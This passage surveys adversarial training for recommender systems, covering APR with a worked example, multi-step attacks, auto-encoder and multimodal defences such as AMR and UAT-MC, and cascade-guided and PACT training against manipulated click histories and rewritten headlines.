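With one perturbation per embedding, the attacker has to compromise between triples. Suppose one customer bought the toaster and another did not. Moving the toaster's embedding so that its score falls for both customers raises the loss on the first customer's triples but lowers it on the second's. The APR objective forces this compromise because it uses the single set of perturbations that maximises the BPR loss over all the data.

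The training algorithm solves an easier problem. It computes new perturbations for each triple, or each small batch of triples, and discards them after one update, so the attacker can lower the toaster's score in one update and raise it in the next. He and colleagues use batches of 512 triples, in which each user or item has one perturbation. Most Gowalla users in such a batch appear only once, so in practice almost every triple again has its own attacker. Training against separate attackers is more cautious, because the sum of the separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum.

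The budget ε limits the L2 length of each embedding's perturbation and is the same for a user with two visits as for one with two thousand. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) point out that the embeddings can move when a platform updates its model for new users or products. They do not assume that an intruder edits the embeddings.

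### One step of APR, worked through

Xiangnan He and colleagues first train matrix factorisation with ordinary BPR for 1,000 epochs, each drawing as many triples as there are recorded interactions. By then the model has mostly converged. They argue that perturbations help only once the model begins to overfit, and that ordinary training is enough before then.

The adversarial phase starts from these embeddings. Each step draws a user, an item she chose and one she did not. Suppose their embeddings are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), with ε = 0.5, λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty on large embeddings. The chosen item scores 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the margin is 0.6 and the BPR loss is 0.437.

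The attacker now takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For the user, this direction is the unchosen item's embedding minus the chosen item's, (−0.6, 0.4). For the chosen item, it is the negative of the user's embedding, (−1, 0), and for the unchosen item, it is the user's embedding, (1, 0). Each gradient is the corresponding vector multiplied by 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.354 here.

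The attacker then scales each gradient to length ε. With a single triple, the factor 0.354 and λ both cancel, so every embedding moves by the full 0.5 however well the model already ranks the pair. In a batch, the attacker adds the gradients from all triples that share an embedding and then scales the sum, so badly ranked pairs have more influence on the direction.

| | Before | Perturbation | Under attack | After the update |
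|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 0) | (−0.416, 0.277) | (0.584, 0.277) | (0.998, −0.038) |
| Chosen item | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.870, 0.216) |
| Unchosen item | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.130, 0.584) |

Under attack, the chosen item scores 0.231 and the unchosen item 0.575. The margin falls to −0.345, so the unchosen item now ranks higher, and the loss rises to 0.880.

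The trainer minimises the BPR loss plus λ times the perturbed loss, here 0.437 + 0.880. It holds the perturbations fixed, adds the gradients of the two losses and moves the original embeddings in the direction opposite to the sum. For the chosen item, the BPR loss contributes 0.354 × (1, 0) to the update direction. The perturbed loss contributes 0.585 × (0.584, 0.277), where 0.585 is 1 − σ(−0.345) and the vector is the user's perturbed embedding. Adding a tenth of the total, (0.696, 0.162), moves the chosen item to (0.870, 0.216). The unchosen item moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

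After the APR update, the clean margin is about 0.75. A fresh attack on the updated embeddings lowers it to −0.20, compared with −0.345 before the update. For comparison, an ordinary BPR step with twice the learning rate moves the embeddings about as far. It raises the clean margin slightly more, to 0.78, but leaves the margin under attack lower, at −0.23. The difference comes partly from the second coordinates of the two items. The ordinary loss does not change them because the user's second coordinate is zero. The attack makes that coordinate nonzero, so the APR update changes them as well.

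The trainer repeats these steps until the model converges or its accuracy on held-out validation data starts to fall. The embeddings that He and colleagues use have 64 entries, and the optimiser is Adagrad, which divides each step by a running measure of past gradients.

### How much the perturbations hurt afterwards

He and colleagues tested the finished models with the same kind of one-step attack. They paired each recorded interaction with one random unchosen item, used all these triples together to compute one perturbation for each embedding, and measured how far NDCG at 100 fell on the hidden test items. The table gives the percentage fall for models trained with BPR alone and with APR at ε = 0.5.

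| ε in the attack | Training | Gowalla | Yelp | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | BPR | 26.3 | 22.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | APR | 2.9 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 | BPR | 53.0 | 42.7 | 25.1 |
| 1 | APR | 13.2 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | BPR | 78.0 | 63.8 | 55.7 |
| 2 | APR | 29.2 | 31.0 | 23.4 |

The APR models lost less in every case, including at two and four times the training budget. Their NDCG fell gradually as the budget grew, whereas the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just beyond its training budget.

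A small loss of accuracy on pairs can cause a large fall in NDCG. At ε = 1 on Gowalla, the perturbation removed more than half of the BPR model's NDCG but reduced its accuracy on the training triples by only 5.1 per cent. With 52,400 places to rank, an item that loses one more comparison in twenty drops by about 2,600 positions, far outside a list of 100.

Part of APR's advantage in this test may come from the length of the embeddings. He and colleagues found that APR increased the total size of the embeddings during training, while the usual L2 penalty reduced it. The perturbation has a fixed length, so it has less effect on longer embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same problem when they perturbed the internal values of their networks.

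Doubling every embedding in the worked example raises the clean margin from 0.6 to 2.4 and the margin under attack from −0.345 to 0.095. The attack no longer reverses the pair, but the recommender ranks every item exactly as before. We can estimate from the table how much scaling alone would produce results like APR's. On Gowalla, the APR model at ε = 2 lost about as much as the BPR model at ε = 0.5, so quadrupling the BPR embeddings would have a similar effect. On Pinterest, the APR model at ε = 2 lost slightly less than the BPR model at ε = 1, so doubling them would nearly be enough.

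Xiangnan He and colleagues reply that merely scaling up the embeddings cannot improve recommendations on clean data, and APR did improve them. This shows that training did more than lengthen the embeddings, but not how much of the robustness comes from their length. Testing with ε set to a fraction of the average embedding length would answer that.

### Choosing ε and λ

With λ fixed at 1, He and colleagues got the best recommendations when ε was about 0.5. Below 0.1, the model behaved much like one trained with BPR. Above 1, its accuracy dropped sharply because the perturbations overwhelmed what the embeddings had learned.

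The weight λ mattered much less. With ε at 0.5, accuracy rose gradually as λ increased to 1, then stayed level up to 1,000. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) extended this test by removing the ordinary BPR loss, which corresponds to an infinite λ. On four data sets, training on the perturbed loss alone gave about the same accuracy as training on both. The perturbed loss also rewards the right order, and a model that ranks a pair correctly under attack will usually rank it correctly without the attack.

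The optimiser, Adagrad, probably explains part of this insensitivity in He and colleagues' experiments. Adagrad largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so a huge λ hardly lengthens its steps. Plain gradient descent doesn't cancel this factor. In the worked example, it would move the chosen item's embedding by about 38 units at λ = 1,000, although the embedding's length is less than 1. The flat range up to 1,000 therefore doesn't show that every λ within it is safe with plain gradient descent.

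He and colleagues chose these settings by NDCG on clean validation data, so an ε of 0.5 is the best budget for accuracy in their experiments, and a larger one may give more robustness. The best budget also depends on the model and the length of its embeddings. In the 2020 conference paper *Directional Adversarial Training for Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues used a neural version of matrix factorisation with embeddings of 32 entries. They found that the best ε was 0.7 on one data set and 1 on two others. The best λ was 1 or 10, and accuracy declined at values above the best one.

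Xu and colleagues also perturb in a different direction. They argue that the direction that raises the loss fastest can move a user's embedding away from those of people with similar tastes, and they show one user whose ten nearest neighbours changed a great deal under APR's perturbation. Their method instead moves a user towards one of her 20 nearest neighbours, an item she chose towards another she chose, and an item she did not choose towards another she did not choose. The attacker controls only how far each embedding moves along that line.

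The choice of neighbours mattered. When Xu and colleagues moved embeddings towards random users and items, the model mostly did worse on the two sparsest data sets than it did without adversarial training. But they measured only accuracy on clean data. Their attacker can move embeddings in far fewer directions than APR's can, so we have no reason to expect the trained model to withstand perturbations in the directions they left out.

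### Attacks with more than one step

The single gradient step in the worked example falls well short of the worst case. The attacker computes each of the three perturbations as if the other two embeddings stayed still. Once both items have moved, the unchosen item has the larger entry in each coordinate, and the user's perturbation then weakens the attack by raising the margin from −0.4 to −0.345. The best attack within the same limits moves the user to about (1.20, 0.46) and the items accordingly, which lowers the margin to −0.75 and raises the loss to 1.14.

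A multi-step attack corrects such mistakes by recomputing the gradients after each small step. Anelli and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on matrix factorisation, using LastFM listening records and MovieLens film ratings. They trained the APR models against one-step perturbations with λ = 1, as He and colleagues had done, and set ε to 0.5 in the attacks. The table gives NDCG at 10. The multi-step column shows the average for projected gradient descent across runs with different numbers of steps.

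| Data and training | No attack | One step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| LastFM, APR | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| MovieLens, APR | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

On LastFM, the one-step attack lowered the APR model's NDCG by 11 per cent, and the multi-step attack by 57 per cent. The multi-step attack lowered the BPR model's NDCG by 95 per cent, and after about 25 steps the model did no better than a recommender that picks items at random. Starting the attack from a random point instead of the original embeddings made almost no difference. Anelli and colleagues published a version of this work in 2021 as *MSAP*, which also concluded that several steps do much more harm than one.

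Anelli and colleagues also report that 25 steps with ε of about 0.1 did as much harm as one step with ε = 0.5, so that the multi-step attack needs only a fifth of the budget. But the two budgets are hard to compare, because the one-step attack limits the length of the whole perturbation to ε, while the multi-step attack limits each entry to ε. With 64 entries, a perturbation that stays within 0.1 in every entry can be 0.8 long. The 25 steps, each of length ε/4, can add up to 0.625, more than the 0.5 allowed to the single step. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from a longer perturbation rather than a better direction.

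Even so, the earlier robustness figures may not hold for multi-step attacks. Under such an attack, a model trained only with one-step perturbations lost about half its NDCG or slightly more. The BPR model lost much more on LastFM and somewhat more on MovieLens, but He and colleagues had measured losses of only 3 to 5 per cent for adversarial training at ε = 0.5. Anelli and colleagues did not train a model against the multi-step attack and left better defences to later work.

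The effect of an attack also depends on how dense the data are. Anelli and colleagues kept only the more active users and more popular films in MovieLens, which made the data denser. As the share of user–film pairs with a recorded rating rose from 5.1 to 13.9 per cent, the BPR model's loss under the multi-step attack fell from 44 to 29 per cent. Density made much less difference to the APR model.

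### Perturbing the inside of a deeper network

Matrix factorisation has only embeddings to perturb, but a neural recommender also has layers of weights, so the trainer must decide which of these to perturb. Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018) studied this choice in an auto-encoder in *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*. One set of weights (the encoder) compresses the list of items a user has chosen into a few numbers, and another set (the decoder) expands those numbers into a score for every item. The network also adds the user's embedding to the compressed numbers.

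Researchers perturbed each part of a trained network in turn and measured the hit ratio at 5, which is how often the hidden item ranked in the top five when compared with 200 others. On MovieLens, the hit ratio was 0.571 without an attack. It fell to 0.514 when they perturbed the encoder weights and to 0.32 when they perturbed the decoder weights. On the smaller FilmTrust data, perturbing the decoder reduced it from 0.813 to 0.190, while perturbing the encoder had hardly any effect. Random noise in either the encoder or the decoder did almost no harm.

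Perturbing the user embeddings or the compressed numbers also had little effect. Yuan and colleagues explain that there are far fewer of these values than there are weights, and that the user embedding only supplements the list of chosen items, whereas in matrix factorisation it is the model's only representation of the user. Copying APR by perturbing only this network's user embeddings would therefore train it against perturbations that do little harm.

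Yuan and colleagues therefore train on three losses: an ordinary one, one with perturbed encoder weights and one with perturbed decoder weights. Each perturbed loss has its own λ. They call the model the adversarial collaborative auto-encoder (ACAE). As in APR, ordinary training comes first. To test the model, they trained versions with decoder perturbations of different sizes and attacked the decoder of each with ε = 8. The table gives the hit ratio at 5.

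| ε in training | MovieLens, clean | MovieLens, attacked | FilmTrust, clean | FilmTrust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 0.415 | 0.813 | 0.669 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.843 | 0.699 |
| 7 | 0.585 | 0.537 | 0.820 | 0.729 |
| 15 | 0.569 | 0.551 | 0.774 | 0.739 |

The budget that is best for accuracy gives little protection. At ε = 1, the MovieLens model has the highest clean hit ratio but still loses 24 per cent of it under attack, compared with 27 per cent for the ordinary model, which has no adversarial training. At ε = 15 it loses only 3 per cent, and its clean hit ratio is just below the ordinary model's. Tuning on clean accuracy would pick ε = 1 over ε = 15, so a trainer who wants robustness has to measure it directly. These budgets can't be compared with APR's 0.5, because the formula applies ε to a whole weight matrix instead of a single embedding.

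The weights λ also need more careful tuning than in APR. With perturbations on both the encoder and the decoder, increasing the decoder's λ made the MovieLens hit ratio rise, fall, rise again and finally fall. The position where perturbations did the most harm under attack was not the best one to perturb in training for accuracy. Training with only the encoder weights perturbed reached a hit ratio of 0.599, compared with 0.586 for only the decoder weights.

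ACAE has two weight matrices to perturb. In a network with many layers, computing a separate perturbed loss for each layer would make every update much slower. Random layer-wise training avoids this by perturbing one randomly chosen layer per update, which also removes the need to choose a layer in advance. However, if the layers differ in sensitivity as much as the parts of the auto-encoder do, many updates will perturb layers where the perturbation does little harm.

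### The extra cost, and a way round it

APR needs two gradients for each update. The first, taken at the original embeddings, gives both the directions of the perturbations and the gradient of the ordinary loss. The second is the gradient of the perturbed loss. Chen and colleagues measured the time per epoch of BPR, APR and their own method, SharpCF, on the same GPUs.

| Data | BPR | APR | SharpCF |
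|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 16.5 s | 30.5 s | 17.1 s |
| Gowalla | 28.3 s | 50.1 s | 28.7 s |
| Yelp | 45.8 s | 88.6 s | 46.1 s |
| Amazon books | 127.8 s | 230.1 s | 128.9 s |

APR took between 1.8 and 1.9 times as long as BPR. SharpCF avoids nearly all of this extra time by not using an attacker. It builds on the observation that the perturbed loss equals the ordinary loss plus the increase caused by the worst perturbation. Chen and colleagues call this increase the sharpness of the loss. Adversarial training therefore looks for embeddings where the loss is low and stays low nearby, as sharpness-aware minimisation does for neural networks in general.

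For a small perturbation, the sharpness is roughly ε times the length of the gradient. In the worked example, the three gradients have lengths 0.256, 0.354 and 0.354, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.48. The worst perturbation raises the loss by 0.70, from 0.437 to 1.14, so the estimate is rough at this budget. A trainer could penalise the gradient's length directly, but that requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute.

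SharpCF uses the model's own history instead. A gradient step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so a loss that falls quickly from one epoch to the next suggests large gradients. Slowing the fall should therefore steer training towards flatter regions. In its final form, SharpCF stores the score of every chosen item and penalises the squared difference between the current score and the score three epochs earlier. If the kettle scored 4 three epochs ago and scores 4.6 now, the change adds 0.36 to the penalty, before averaging over the batch and multiplying by a weight.

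The penalty starts only after 200 epochs of ordinary BPR. The best penalty weights were around 0.1 to 1, and accuracy dropped quickly at 10. Comparing with scores from one to seven epochs earlier gave similar results. Chen and colleagues call the extra memory negligible, but storing three epochs of scores for their Amazon data takes about 9 million numbers, roughly half as many as the embeddings contain.

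The argument from adversarial training to this penalty has several loose steps. It replaces the change in loss with its square, then replaces the loss with the scores of chosen items alone, which Chen and colleagues justify by experiment. They also give a theoretical bound on the error on new data, but the bound weakens as the embeddings grow relative to the perturbation budget, and He and colleagues observed such growth during APR training.

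Chen and colleagues never attacked the trained models. They measured accuracy, where SharpCF did slightly better than APR, and plotted the loss as they moved the parameters in a random direction. The plots were flatter for APR and SharpCF than for BPR. But random perturbations hardly harm even an ordinary BPR model, so flatness in a random direction is weak evidence of flatness in the worst direction. SharpCF takes less computation than APR and is an alternative for someone who wants APR's regularising effect, but it has not been shown to work as a defence.

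### Signs that a run is going wrong

The simplest check is to record the ordinary and perturbed losses together. The perturbed loss should be clearly higher than the ordinary loss, and also higher than the loss under random perturbations of the same length. If it is not, the code may be moving the embeddings in the wrong direction or computing the gradient from the wrong triples.

Accuracy can fall right after the switch to adversarial training and still recover. Yuan and colleagues saw an immediate improvement on MovieLens, where they used small perturbations. On FilmTrust, where the perturbations were larger, accuracy dropped severely and then climbed to a peak at around epoch 800. If accuracy stays below that of the ordinary model, ε is probably too large. On their sparsest data, DVD ratings from Ciao, this happened once ε reached about 2.4 to 2.8, while MovieLens tolerated values of 9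 to 11. Large values also made the hit ratio fluctuate more from one epoch to the next.

Adversarial training can still overfit. Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy decline after about 900 epochs on both Ciao and FilmTrust, so the trainer should keep the model that performs best on validation data instead of the last one. A single metric may not be enough to identify the best model. When He and colleagues continued ordinary BPR training beyond 1,000 epochs on Pinterest, the hit ratio fell while NDCG kept rising.

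Growing embeddings are harder to notice because they make the results look better. If the average embedding length keeps rising, a fixed ε becomes a weaker attack, and the perturbed loss falls even if the ranking has not changed. Recording ε as a fraction of the average length reveals the problem, because the fraction shrinks as the embeddings grow. Occasionally running a multi-step attack on a saved copy of the model also shows whether it has learned to withstand more than the single-step attack used in training.

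The trainer should also count how many different items the model recommends across all users. On LastFM, before any attack, the top-10 lists from Anelli and colleagues' BPR model contained 6,220 different items, while those from the APR model contained 3,847. On MovieLens the number fell from 2,247 to 1,486. NDCG rose in both cases, so a trainer who measured only accuracy would have missed the drop.

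## Training against altered images, text and click histories

Outsiders cannot edit the embeddings that APR perturbs, but sellers choose the photographs and wording of their own listings. A defence can therefore train against changes that someone could make. In practice, most methods perturb a vector computed from the image or click history, because gradients work on vectors, so researchers must test separately whether a real change could produce the same perturbation.

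### Pictures as feature vectors

Visual Bayesian Personalised Ranking (VBPR) adds image features to matrix factorisation. A pretrained image network turns each item's photograph into a long feature vector c, and a learned matrix E maps c to a vector the same length as the embeddings. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) introduced Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), which builds on a simplified VBPR. In this simplified model, the score for a user with embedding p and an item with embedding q is p·(q + Ec).

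Barely visible changes to the pixels of a few Pinterest images made VBPR rank an image the user had chosen below images she had not chosen. AMR nevertheless perturbs the image features rather than the pixels. Perturbing pixels would require a gradient through the whole image network at every update, and training that network on sparse click data could make it overfit. The image network therefore stays as fragile as before, and AMR changes only how the recommender uses the network's output.

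The attacker may move each item's feature vector by an L2 distance of up to ε to raise the BPR loss. Unlike in APR, the user's embedding is fixed, so for one triple the margin is linear in the perturbation and one gradient step gives the exact worst case. This step lowers the chosen item's score by ε times the length of Eᵀp, which is the user's taste expressed in image features, and raises the unchosen item's score by the same amount. If that length is 3 and ε is 0.1, the margin falls by 0.6. In a batch, where an item can appear in several triples, the step only approximates the worst case.

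Training otherwise follows APR, starting from a trained VBPR model. Tang and colleagues ranked each hidden item against 999 others. The hit ratio at 10 rose from 0.183 to 0.203 on Pinterest and from 0.175 to 0.186 on Amazon's women's products. On Pinterest it rose by 74 per cent for images absent from the training data and by 6 per cent for the rest. A new image has no learned embedding, so its score depends entirely on its features, which is where regularising E helps most. An epoch took about three times as long as with VBPR. Like APR's, these gains are in accuracy on unaltered data, and they don't show that the model would resist a seller's doctored photograph.

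### Defending every item because the target is unknown

*Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) trains a recommender against a seller who alters both the picture and the text of one item to get it into as many top-50 lists as possible. Unlike an attacker who uses fake users, this seller can wait until the model is running before choosing which item to promote, so the trainer does not know in advance which item to protect.

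Their method, UAT-MC (untargeted adversarial training with multimodal coordination), treats every item as a possible target. For each triple, it perturbs the picture and text features of both items to raise the BPR loss. This promotes the unchosen item on a small scale by lifting it towards or above the chosen one. Because unchosen items are sampled at random, almost every item is promoted this way during training. Xian and colleagues argue that a model that resists perturbations in any direction will also resist the direction a seller needs. But the training attack tries to reverse single pairs, while a seller needs one change that works on thousands of users at once, so the argument should be tested with the seller's objective.

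The budget is 10 per cent of the length of the feature vector. The features come from pre-trained networks and stay fixed during training. The model therefore cannot weaken the attack by lengthening them, as APR can with its embeddings, but it can still learn to rely on them less.

The "coordination" in the name addresses a difficulty with attacking two inputs together. If a new photograph appeals mainly to one group of users and a new description to another, the two changes pull the item in different directions and may win over neither group. For each target, Xian and colleagues listed the users who contributed most to the picture gradient and those who contributed most to the text gradient. The number of users on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the data and model. Repeating this analysis throughout training would be too slow,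 so UAT-MC instead takes the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, multiplies it by a weight α, and adds the result to what the attacker maximises.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on Amazon data with VBPR and with MMGCN, which builds a separate graph of users and items for each kind of content. They attacked 100 obscure items, each with only five recorded interactions, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of users who had the target item in their top 50 under a coordinated ten-step attack with a 10 per cent budget. The last column gives the change in recall at 10 without an attack. Recall at 10 equals the hit ratio here because each user has one hidden item.

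| Data and model | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | UAT-MC, attacked | Change in clean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667 | 4.143 | 1.544 | −5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622 | 3.421 | 0.520 | −17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025 | 7.279 | 0.026 | −13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024 | 0.581 | 0.041 | −18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036 | 1.438 | 0.038 | −13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014 | 9.134 | 0.032 | −8% |

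On the Sports dataset, the attack on undefended VBPR increased the number of users whose lists included an item from about nine to about 2,600. With UAT-MC, the number stayed at about nine. The defence was weakest for VBPR on the Baby dataset, where the attack still more than doubled the item's exposure.

Recall fell in all six cases. Xian and colleagues also varied λ from 1 to 10 and α from 0.1 to 10, and found that the settings with better recommendations were usually easier to attack. AMR had raised accuracy with much the same training, but Tang and colleagues chose its budget for accuracy, whereas UAT-MC uses a budget large enough to protect against attacks. The adversarial auto-encoder in the previous section showed the same split between accuracy and protection.

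Most of the protection comes from perturbing the features. The same training without coordination cut the percentage increase in exposure by at least 97 per cent in four of the six cases, by 77 per cent for VBPR on Clothing and by 44 per cent for VBPR on Baby. Coordination helped most for VBPR on Clothing, where it lowered the remaining increase from 898 to 28 per cent. Adding coordination to the attacks on undefended models raised the exposure achieved by less than 4 per cent of its value, so it is hard to attribute the benefit to a stronger training attack, which is the explanation Xian and colleagues give. The cosine term may be acting as another regulariser.

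### How large the training budget has to be

Xian and colleagues then trained models at four budgets and attacked each model at the same four budgets. The table gives the percentage increase in the target's exposure for VBPR on Clothing, under a one-step attack without coordination.

| Training budget | Attack at 2.5% | Attack at 5% | Attack at 7.5% | Attack at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 519 | 1,508 | 3,558 |
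| 2.5% | 80 | 328 | 1,004 | 2,487 |
| 5% | 34 | 100 | 245 | 522 |
| 7.5% | 13 | 36 | 67 | 124 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 27 |

A platform that expects small edits would have to train against much larger ones. When a model was trained with a budget of 2.5 per cent, an attack of the same size still raised exposure by 80 per cent, while training at 10 per cent reduced the increase to 3 per cent. The grid does not include accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost with each increase in the training budget.

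Results for the other combinations vary considerably. MMGCN on Clothing gained most of its protection from the smallest training budget, which cut the increase under the 10 per cent attack from 13,282 to 305 per cent. VBPR on Baby was still vulnerable to an increase of 144 per cent after training at 10 per cent. For MMGCN on Sports with both budgets at 10 per cent, the paper reports 0.00 per cent in its main results but 6.38 per cent in the grid, so small differences between cells are weak evidence. The grid also stops at 10 per cent for both budgets and uses only one-step attacks.

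### Edits that a creator can really make

A seller uploads a picture, but the feature vector found in training may not correspond to any picture, and real edits may exceed the perturbation budget. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked this on newly uploaded short videos. Their attacker adds captions and stickers to the cover, recolours or crops it, and appends hashtags to the title, trying up to 200 variants per target. Every variant passes through a simulation of the platform's compression and cropping.

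Before that processing, an attack on individual pixels put the video in the top 500 for 91.5 per cent of the intended users. Afterwards, it did so for 0.6 per cent. Visible edits still worked after the processing. On an undefended model that takes the cover, title and frames as input, they moved a video up by an average of 29.2 percentile points among users interested in something unrelated.

Wang and colleagues then trained this model with AMR and with UAT-MC. UAT-MC reduced the gain to 16.5 points and lowered NDCG at 10 by 13 per cent. AMR reduced it to 2.4 points but lowered NDCG by 36 per cent. Real edits moved the features much further than these budgets allow, and larger budgets ruined the recommendations.

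The attacker also tried keywords and fonts that had been set aside for a separate test. This attack gained 18.9 points against AMR and 19.5 against UAT-MC, compared with 17.9 against the undefended model. The result shows that training against small changes to features can leave ordinary edits as effective as before. It doesn't prove that AMR's protection depends on familiar words, because the models tested may have been the versions trained with a smaller budget, which had barely reduced the gain from the original edits either.

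Both methods improved the ranking of new videos, as AMR had done for new Pinterest images in 2018. Recall at 100 on new videos rose from 0.113 to 0.149 with AMR and to 0.142 with UAT-MC, but a model that used only the video frames reached 0.170. Wang and colleagues therefore propose to rank new videos by their frames and to cap how far the cover and title can move a score. With the smallest cap they tested, edits to the cover and title gained 5.4 points, and a proof shows that the average gain cannot exceed 7.5 points for any cover or title. NDCG in the final list was within 4 per cent of the undefended system's. This approach bounds the worst-case average gain without adversarial training, but it does not protect against someone who splices popular footage into the video itself. On a second data set, the frames-only model ranked new videos no better than the undefended one.

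### Click histories

Recommenders that predict a user's next item from the sequence of past clicks depend heavily on the latest ones. In *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023), Tan, Heinecke and colleagues replaced single items in the histories of Amazon video buyers. Replacing the first or middle item lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent, but replacing the last lowered NDCG at 10 by 23.6 per cent. An outsider can't normally rewrite someone's history, so the practical worry is a misclick that changes what the user sees next.

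They trace the weakness to how such models train. The model predicts each item in a history from the items before it, so early clicks take part in more predictions than late ones. Tan and colleagues give each click a cascade value, which estimates how many training predictions it influences, and divide the click's perturbation by that value. In a history of 50 clicks on items that nobody else clicked, the first click has a value of 50 and the last a value of 1, so the last click receives a perturbation 50 times as large.

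Clicks by other users on the same item add to a click's value in proportion to the chance that their histories fall in the same training batch. Suppose 100 other users in the Video data clicked an item, and each of their clicks had 25 positions left to influence. With batches of 128 drawn from 24,303 users, those clicks add about 13. A final click on that item then has a value of about 14 and receives about a fourteenth of the perturbation that a final click on an item no one else clicked would get.

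Training perturbs the embeddings of the items in the history, rather than replacing the items, and penalises the distance between the resulting user vector and the original one. That distance is zero when there is no perturbation, so its gradient gives no direction at that point and the search has to start from a small displacement. A further loss uses perturbed versions of the user vector and the candidate items' vectors, much as APR does. Tan and colleagues train with both losses for 100 epochs after 500 epochs of ordinary training, with ε = 10. Accuracy was best with ε between 10 and 20 and fell above 30.

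The experiments covered SASRec, which uses attention, and GRU4Rec, a recurrent network. Each model ranked the hidden item against every item not already in the user's history. The table gives NDCG at 10, and its middle column gives results for the same training without the cascade values.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Adversarial, no cascade values | Cascade-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.1359 | 0.1519 | 0.1546 |
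| SASRec, Beauty | 0.0264 | 0.0313 | 0.0320 |
| SASRec, Video | 0.0441 | 0.0557 | 0.0606 |
| SASRec, Clothing | 0.0088 | 0.0103 | 0.0107 |
| GRU4Rec, MovieLens | 0.1255 | 0.1345 | 0.1360 |
| GRU4Rec, Beauty | 0.0228 | 0.0285 | 0.0298 |
| GRU4Rec, Video | 0.0442 | 0.0496 | 0.0520 |
| GRU4Rec, Clothing | 0.0072 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 |

Adversarial training with cascade values improves on ordinary training by 8 to 37 per cent, but in most rows adversarial training without them gives more than half of that gain. The cascade values matter most for GRU4Rec on Clothing, where adversarial training without them did not help.

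The robustness test does use real items. Tan and colleagues found the most harmful direction for an item's embedding and replaced the item with a nearby one in that direction. Longer embeddings alone can't produce a good result in this test, because the attacker swaps whole items and isn't limited to a fixed distance. When they replaced up to five items at the end of each history, SASRec lost accuracy more slowly after cascade-guided training. On the three Amazon data sets, the cascade-guided model ranked better with five items replaced than the ordinary model did on clean histories, partly because it was already more accurate before the attack.

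### Text, where there is no small step

Text is harder to perturb than images because an image's features can shift slightly in any direction, but no word lies a tiny distance from "storm" in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers working on text classifiers have instead perturbed the vectors that represent the words, though the result usually matches no sentence that anyone could write. It is also unclear how to set the budget, because adding "not" can reverse a headline's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

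*PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains on a collection of actual rewrites instead of searching for the worst perturbation. It deals with news, where a publisher can use a language model to rephrase headlines so that they rank higher without changing the facts. The attacker must therefore preserve the headline's meaning, so a rewrite enters the collection only if it keeps the people, events, quantities, qualifications and attributions of the original.

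The rewritten headlines come from 16 sources. Twelve are prompts for a particular tone, sentiment or publisher's style. The other four are language models fine-tuned to rewrite headlines so that they rank higher. Two of these use LANCE, which trains the model on pairs of rewrites that the recommender ranked differently, and two use ATR-2FT, which trains it on a promotion loss computed with the recommender's representation of news.

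Each time a headline appears in training, PACT picks one of its rewrites at random and scores both versions for the same reader. It divides the difference between the two scores by the typical spread of scores, then squares the result to get a penalty. If the original scores 2.0, the rewrite 2.6 and the spread is 0.5, the penalty is (0.6/0.5)² = 1.44. The trainer adds the penalty, with a weight of 0.3, to the ordinary loss on clicks. Without the click loss, a model could avoid the penalty by giving every story the same score. Because PACT uses only one rewrite at a time, the computation per update does not increase with the number of rewrites available.

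Training on randomly sampled attacks is weaker than adversarial training as defined earlier, because over many draws it minimises the average penalty in the stock rather than the largest. Suppose a headline has 16 rewrites, where 15 leave its score unchanged and one raises it by twice the typical spread. The average penalty is 0.25 and the worst is 4. An attacker would use the one rewrite that works, and might find a better one outside the stock. PACT therefore gives no worst-case guarantee, even for the rewrites it trained on.

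### How PACT performed against unfamiliar rewriters

Chen and colleagues tested three news recommenders (NAML, NRMS and LSTUR) against three attacks (a plain prompt, ATR-2FT and LANCE). All three attacks used Google's Gemma 4 models, and the defence used no Gemma model. Each attack rewrote 300 headlines at once in a catalogue of 42,416 articles. The table gives the percentage of reader–headline pairs in which the rewrite improved the headline's rank, first without a defence and then with PACT.

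| Attack | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50.3 → 48.9 | 51.1 → 49.2 | 50.6 → 49.0 |
| ATR-2FT | 55.7 → 53.4 | 56.2 → 53.8 | 51.8 → 49.3 |
| LANCE | 57.1 → 52.6 | 61.4 → 55.4 | 56.6 → 53.3 |

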